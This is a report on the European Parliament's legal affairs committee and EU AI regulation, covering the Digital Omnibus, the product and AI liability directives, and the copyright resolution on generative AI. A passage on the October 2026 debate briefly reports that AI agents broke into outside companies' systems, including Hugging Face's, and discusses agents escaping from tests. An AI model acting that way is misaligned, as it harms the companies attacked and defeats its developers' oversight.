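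The lead rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari (EPP, Sweden) for IMCO and Michael McNamara (Renew Europe, Ireland) for LIBE, as Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported. ITRE decided not to give an opinion. JURI's rapporteur was Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green. The committee adopted his opinion on 24 February 2026 by 18 votes to 6. The conservatives (ECR) and the far-right Patriots for Europe voted against. Parliament had already abolished associated status, so the opinion's 59 amendments were only suggestions.

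The joint IMCO and LIBE report, published by the European Parliament (2026), contains JURI's opinion in full. Some of JURI's amendments would have made the Act stricter than the Commission wanted:

- a ban on AI systems that produce sexual or nude images of people without their consent, and on those that generate child sexual abuse material;
- no extra time for existing systems to start marking AI-generated content;
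- continued registration of systems that a company considers exempt from the high-risk rules.

Other proposals would have loosened the Act. Micro-enterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, would have had two more years to comply with the high-risk rules. Machinery would have moved to the part of the Act where sectoral safety law largely applies instead of the Act's own requirements.

One JURI amendment could have undone much of Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It allowed a system on the high-risk list to avoid that classification if the company ensured "meaningful human intervention or review". By providing that oversight, the company could have avoided Article 14 and the other duties for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

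The opinion was also inconsistent. According to one recital, the Omnibus created no new legal categories of AI system, but according to another, AI agents "should constitute a new category". A third ruled out any change to the Act's scope or timetable, although several of JURI's amendments changed both. Such inconsistencies can occur when a committee builds a majority by accepting amendments from many sides.

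JURI defended even its own article on AI literacy weakly. The Commission wanted to replace the duty on companies with a duty on itself and the member states to "encourage" them. JURI wrote in a recital that the companies' duty should not disappear completely, but in the article it only changed "encourage" to "support". A recital cannot impose a duty, so companies would have been free of it. CULT proposed rejecting the Commission's change. IMCO and LIBE chose a middle course, in which companies would have to "support" the AI literacy of their staff.

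IMCO and LIBE adopted their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The plenary approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The final law includes two of JURI's main requests. It bans both kinds of sexual content that JURI had listed. It also postpones the high-risk rules to fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed those as the latest possible dates, with an earlier start if it decided that standards and other support were ready. JURI had voted to remove the option of an earlier start.

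It is less clear how much of this came from JURI. The IMCO and LIBE recital on "nudification" apps shares whole phrases with JURI's, but political groups often table the same amendment in several committees, and CULT had asked for a similar ban.

### The special committee on AI

Parliament also had a special committee on AI (AIDA) from 2020 to 2022. It could study AI across all the committees' remits but had no power to amend legislation. Its influence came mostly through its members. Tudorache chaired it before leading on the Act for LIBE, and Voss wrote its final report while drafting JURI's opinion.

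## AI liability and copyright since 2022

The Commission published two liability proposals on 28 September 2022, and both went to JURI. The revision of the Product Liability Directive, which JURI shared with IMCO, became law. JURI led alone on the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew before the committee voted on it.

In its *Questions and answers on the revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2022), the Commission explained that the 1985 rules left it unclear who was liable for a defective software update or machine learning algorithm. The revised directive treats software as a product, so people injured by software can claim compensation from its developer without proving carelessness. A court can order the developer to hand over evidence, and can presume the defect or its link to the injury when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to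 prove. The directive also addresses much of Delvaux's earlier concern about robots that learn after their sale, because a court must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective.

The AI Liability Directive covered claims that depend on somebody's fault. It left national law to define fault and decide which losses deserve compensation, and changed only how victims could prove their case. Parliament had asked for strict liability in 2020, but the Commission offered only to reconsider it after five years.

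| | Revised Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | A defective product, with no need to prove fault | Fault |
| Who could claim | Individuals | Individuals and businesses |
| Harm covered | Death, injury, damage to property, loss of data | Whatever national law compensates, including discrimination and breaches of privacy |
| Committees | JURI and IMCO jointly | JURI, with IMCO and LIBE as associated committees |
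| Rapporteurs | Pascal Arimont (EPP, Belgium) for JURI, Vlad-Marius Botoş (Renew Europe, Romania) for IMCO | Axel Voss (EPP, Germany) |
| Outcome | Adopted in 2024; applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Withdrawn in October 2025 |

### A rejected job applicant

When the Commission announced the AI Liability Directive, it gave discrimination in recruitment as one of its examples, EUbusiness reported. Suppose an employer uses a program to rank applicants, and it gives a qualified woman a low score because the developer trained it mostly on men's CVs. The employer rejects her without explanation. To win damages from the developer under ordinary fault-based law, she would have to show what it did wrong and how that mistake lowered her score, even though other people hold all the evidence.

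The directive would have first helped her get evidence. Hiring systems are on the AI Act's high-risk list, so she could have asked the developer and the employer for their records and, if they refused, asked a court to order disclosure. She could have done this before suing anyone (Verfassungsblog, 2025), provided she could show her claim was plausible. The court would have limited the order to necessary and proportionate evidence and protected trade secrets. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

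Suppose the records showed that the developer had never made the checks for bias in its training data that the AI Act requires. The court would then have presumed that the unchecked data affected her score, provided this was reasonably likely. Hogan Lovells' *New presumption of causal link relating to AI systems* describes this presumption of causation as a link between the defendant's fault and the system's output. The developer could have rebutted it, for example by retraining the program on balanced data and showing that she still scored badly.

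She would still have had to prove that she didn't get the job because of the low score. With 200 applicants, that might have been the hardest part, and the directive would not have helped her prove it. The directive also did not cover contractual claims. CMS's *Regulating AI systems (Part 2)* noted that German labour courts treat claims for compensation under Germany's main equal treatment law as contractual, so a German applicant would have needed to use general tort law instead.

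Without the directive, the revised product liability rules are of little use to her, since discrimination is not an injury or damage to property. EU equality law is more useful, because if she can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Data protection law also lets her ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. She therefore has a reasonable route to a claim against the employer, and has mainly lost a way to pursue the developer. The directive would have mattered more to victims whom no special law protects. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* gives the example of medical AI that even its users cannot interpret, where it may be unclear whether anyone was at fault.

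### The withdrawal

JURI suspended work on the AI liability directive until the AI Act was finished. In July 2024 the Commission sent a version of the directive that matched the Act's final wording, and JURI then asked Parliament's research service for another impact assessment. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the file, the researchers recommended in September 2024 that the directive also cover general-purpose AI and other software, and become a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Voss planned a draft report for June 2025 and a plenary vote for February 2026, but the Commission lost interest soon after he started work.

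On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported that the Commission left open whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach. Voss called the decision a "strategic mistake".

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, defended the scrapping of the AI liability rules before JURI on 9 April. She argued that member states would have applied a directive in different ways, and that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before adding new rules, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*. Her first argument had some merit, since the proposal let member states keep rules more favourable to victims, but it was a reason to adopt a regulation instead, as Parliament's researchers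 had already recommended. Her second argument implies a long wait for new rules, because the Digital Omnibus has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

Members of the two committees disagreed at the same hearing. Voss said a real digital single market still needed liability rules, and JURI's Sergey Lagodinsky was "very puzzled" by the withdrawal. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal on IMCO, thought existing product liability rules and national law gave consumers enough ways to claim compensation. IMCO's rapporteur, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, had called the directive "premature and unnecessary" in January.

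Voss's own party was also split. In February Andreas Schwab, another German Christian Democrat, told IMCO to concentrate on the AI Act and look at liability again in two years, according to Kroet's *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* (2025). IMCO's group coordinators nevertheless decided that day to keep working on the file. By 20 May, however, the committee had adopted an opinion rejecting the directive by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*.

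JURI tried to save the proposal. Voss and Brando Benifei, who had led on the AI Act for IMCO, wrote to the Commission in April asking it to update the directive in its next digital simplification package, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. In May the European Parliament's Conference of Committee Chairs (2025) told Parliament's President that JURI objected to the withdrawal "by a large majority". JURI explained that Parliament and the Council had paused to let the AI Act finish, not because they were deadlocked. Its account of the timetable was accurate, and the Polish presidency of the Council wanted to continue. But IMCO's vote later that month suggested that Voss might have struggled to find a majority in Parliament, let alone among governments.

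JURI had also commissioned a study from Andrea Bertolini, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, which was published on 24 July 2025. Bertolini argued for strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. Voss had wanted something similar in 2020, though his text allowed for several operators. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*, Bertolini found both the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Liability Directive inadequate for the risks of such systems. The study therefore gave JURI grounds to seek a new law, but little reason to rescue the proposed AI Liability Directive. A week later the Commission confirmed the proposal's withdrawal, which took formal effect in October.

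Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, suspected American pressure because the announcement followed a meeting in Paris between Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US Vice President JD Vance. The timing alone proves little. Wölken asked the Commission for its documents and went to court to get them when it delayed, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025).

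#### Why Parliament did not sue

Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal. On 25 November 2025 it voted by 334 to 294, with 11 abstentions, to pursue a case over another proposal that the Commission had withdrawn at the same time, on standard-essential patents (Euronews, 2025). These patents cover technology that companies must use to meet a technical standard.

Eight days later, JURI voted 20 to 2, with 1 abstention, to recommend that Parliament not sue over the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive (European Parliament, *Minutes*, 2025). MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* cited solid opposition from the centre-right. The patents case was also easier to make because Parliament had already adopted a position on patents in February 2024, so the Commission had discarded finished work. Parliament had not yet voted on AI liability, and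 winning in court would only have revived a proposal that IMCO wanted to reject.

### The debate of October 2026

MEPs raised liability again on 22 October 2026, in a plenary debate on international AI governance. That summer, AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay.

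Van Sparrentak's proposal fits the summer's incidents better than the old directive does. The old directive's disclosure duty covered only high-risk systems, which would often exclude a general-purpose agent that escapes from a test. A company hacked by such an agent could have used the presumption of causation only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The revised Product Liability Directive does not help such a company, because only individuals can claim under it. It also covers only products that a manufacturer has placed on the market or put into service, which excludes a model still in the laboratory.

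Voss proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before release and liability requirements, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. In an interview shortly before the debate, Benifei argued that liability rules were needed because the AI Act's fines punish companies but do not compensate their victims, who still have to prove fault and causation when a system has acted autonomously.

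Arba Kokalari, who had led on the Digital Omnibus for IMCO, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on a "completely different planet". She said the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules, and that Europe had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape the world's rules for it. The AI Act contains no right to compensation, so she did not answer Benifei, though her worry about competitiveness is a reason to keep new duties light. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the directive and that national governments had been reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

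JURI does not appear to have opened a new liability file since the withdrawal. It could draft another formal request for a law, as it did in 2020, but adopting the request would require 361 votes in plenary, and the EPP, Parliament's largest group, is divided.

### Copyright and generative AI

While the liability directive was failing, Voss was also drafting JURI's own-initiative report on copyright and generative AI, a request with no legal force. He had been Parliament's rapporteur for the 2019 copyright directive. Article 4 of that directive allows anyone to copy works to which they have lawful access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, unless the rights holder has opted out. AI developers rely on this exception when they train models.

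In the explanatory statement to the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Voss, who had been Parliament's rapporteur for the 2019 Copyright Directive, wrote that Article 4 of the directive was not drafted to let generative AI use protected works en masse. The AI Act complicates his argument because it requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which makes little sense unless the article applies to training.

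#### What Parliament asked for

Authors cannot opt out of past training, or charge for it, if they do not know it happened. The AI Act requires only a summary of training content. In its template for that summary, the Commission asks large developers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they have scraped. A newspaper might find its own site on that list, but a novelist would learn very little from it. In its resolution, the European Parliament (2026) called for an itemised list of every protected work used in training, and detailed records of what companies' crawlers collect afterwards to answer users' questions.

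If a developer did not comply fully, courts would presume that it had used the work in question. If a novelist sued, the developer would have to prove that her book was not in the training data, and it would pay her reasonable legal costs if she won. The AI Liability Directive similarly eased the burden of proof for the party who could not see the records.

Parliament gave a large role to the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), the agency that registers EU trade marks and designs. It would

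- keep a list of opt-outs in standard formats that machines can read;
- act as the trusted intermediary to which developers disclose their sources;
- support voluntary licensing in each sector.

Collective licences would let a developer deal with one organisation instead of thousands of authors, although any rights holder could still refuse. Parliament opposed a global licence for a flat fee and wanted the parties to negotiate prices. It asked the Commission to examine whether rights holders could be paid immediately and proportionately for past use. It also wanted EU copyright law to apply to any model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained, and models that break the law to be kept off the market.

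The itemised list is the weakest part of this plan. Copyright arises without registration, so a complete list would have to include almost every photograph and blog post in a dataset scraped from the web. Hardly any developer could produce one, so the presumption would apply to nearly all of them. The text is also inconsistent about secrecy. Under one recital, information about the content used is not a trade secret, but under the paragraph on transparency, the Commission is to take account of trade secrets.

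#### From the draft to the vote

JURI adopted the report on 28 January 2026 by 17 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. Henrik Dahl, a Danish member of Voss's own group, voted against it. In *INI on copyright and generative AI*, COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, welcomed the committee's decisions to remove immediate mandatory compensation from Voss's draft, limit the presumption of use and strengthen protection for uses such as quotation and parody.

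In his explanatory statement, which expresses the rapporteur's view and is not part of the resolution, Voss still called for an immediate flat-rate fee of 5 to 7% of companies' global turnover.

COMMUNIA also thought the committee had recognised that the text and data mining exceptions cover AI training. The report implies this by treating ignoring an opt-out as a violation, but the reading is generous because the first paragraph only notes "ambiguities" in how the 2019 directive applies to training.

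COMMUNIA's main remaining objection was to JURI's position on the press. JURI wanted news publishers to have "full control" over the use of their content by AI, and wanted uses beyond training to require their express consent. COMMUNIA feared that this could remove news from the exceptions altogether and harm researchers and public-interest developers. It asked the plenary to correct the passage, but on 10 March Parliament kept JURI's wording and adopted the resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions.

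The cultural sector welcomed the vote, and *AI and copyright* (Szczepanski, 2026) described it as favouring creators' demands over technology companies' arguments. Both sides had lobbied hard. Voss's list of those who gave him input includes Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and Midjourney as well as Universal Music, Axel Springer and the European Writers' Council. Parliament met some of developers' needs by asking for a simple way to check opt-outs and for licensing rules that do not "unduly hinder" AI development. Developers could still object that they would face claims for training that was legal where it took place.

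#### The Commission's response

The Commission welcomed the resolution but made few commitments. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), it said it was preparing a review of the 2019 directive, including the text and data mining exceptions, and would "explore" whether creators needed new measures on licensing and information. It left the meaning of Article 4 to the Court of Justice, where a case on AI and press publishers was pending.

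The Commission's most concrete plan was for opt-outs. It was finishing a study of a register that would recognise protected works by their digital fingerprints, so that an opt-out would still work when somebody copied a picture to another website. It did not say whether EUIPO would run the register. It promised to investigate ways to strengthen rights holders' position in enforcement, but did not mention the presumption of use.
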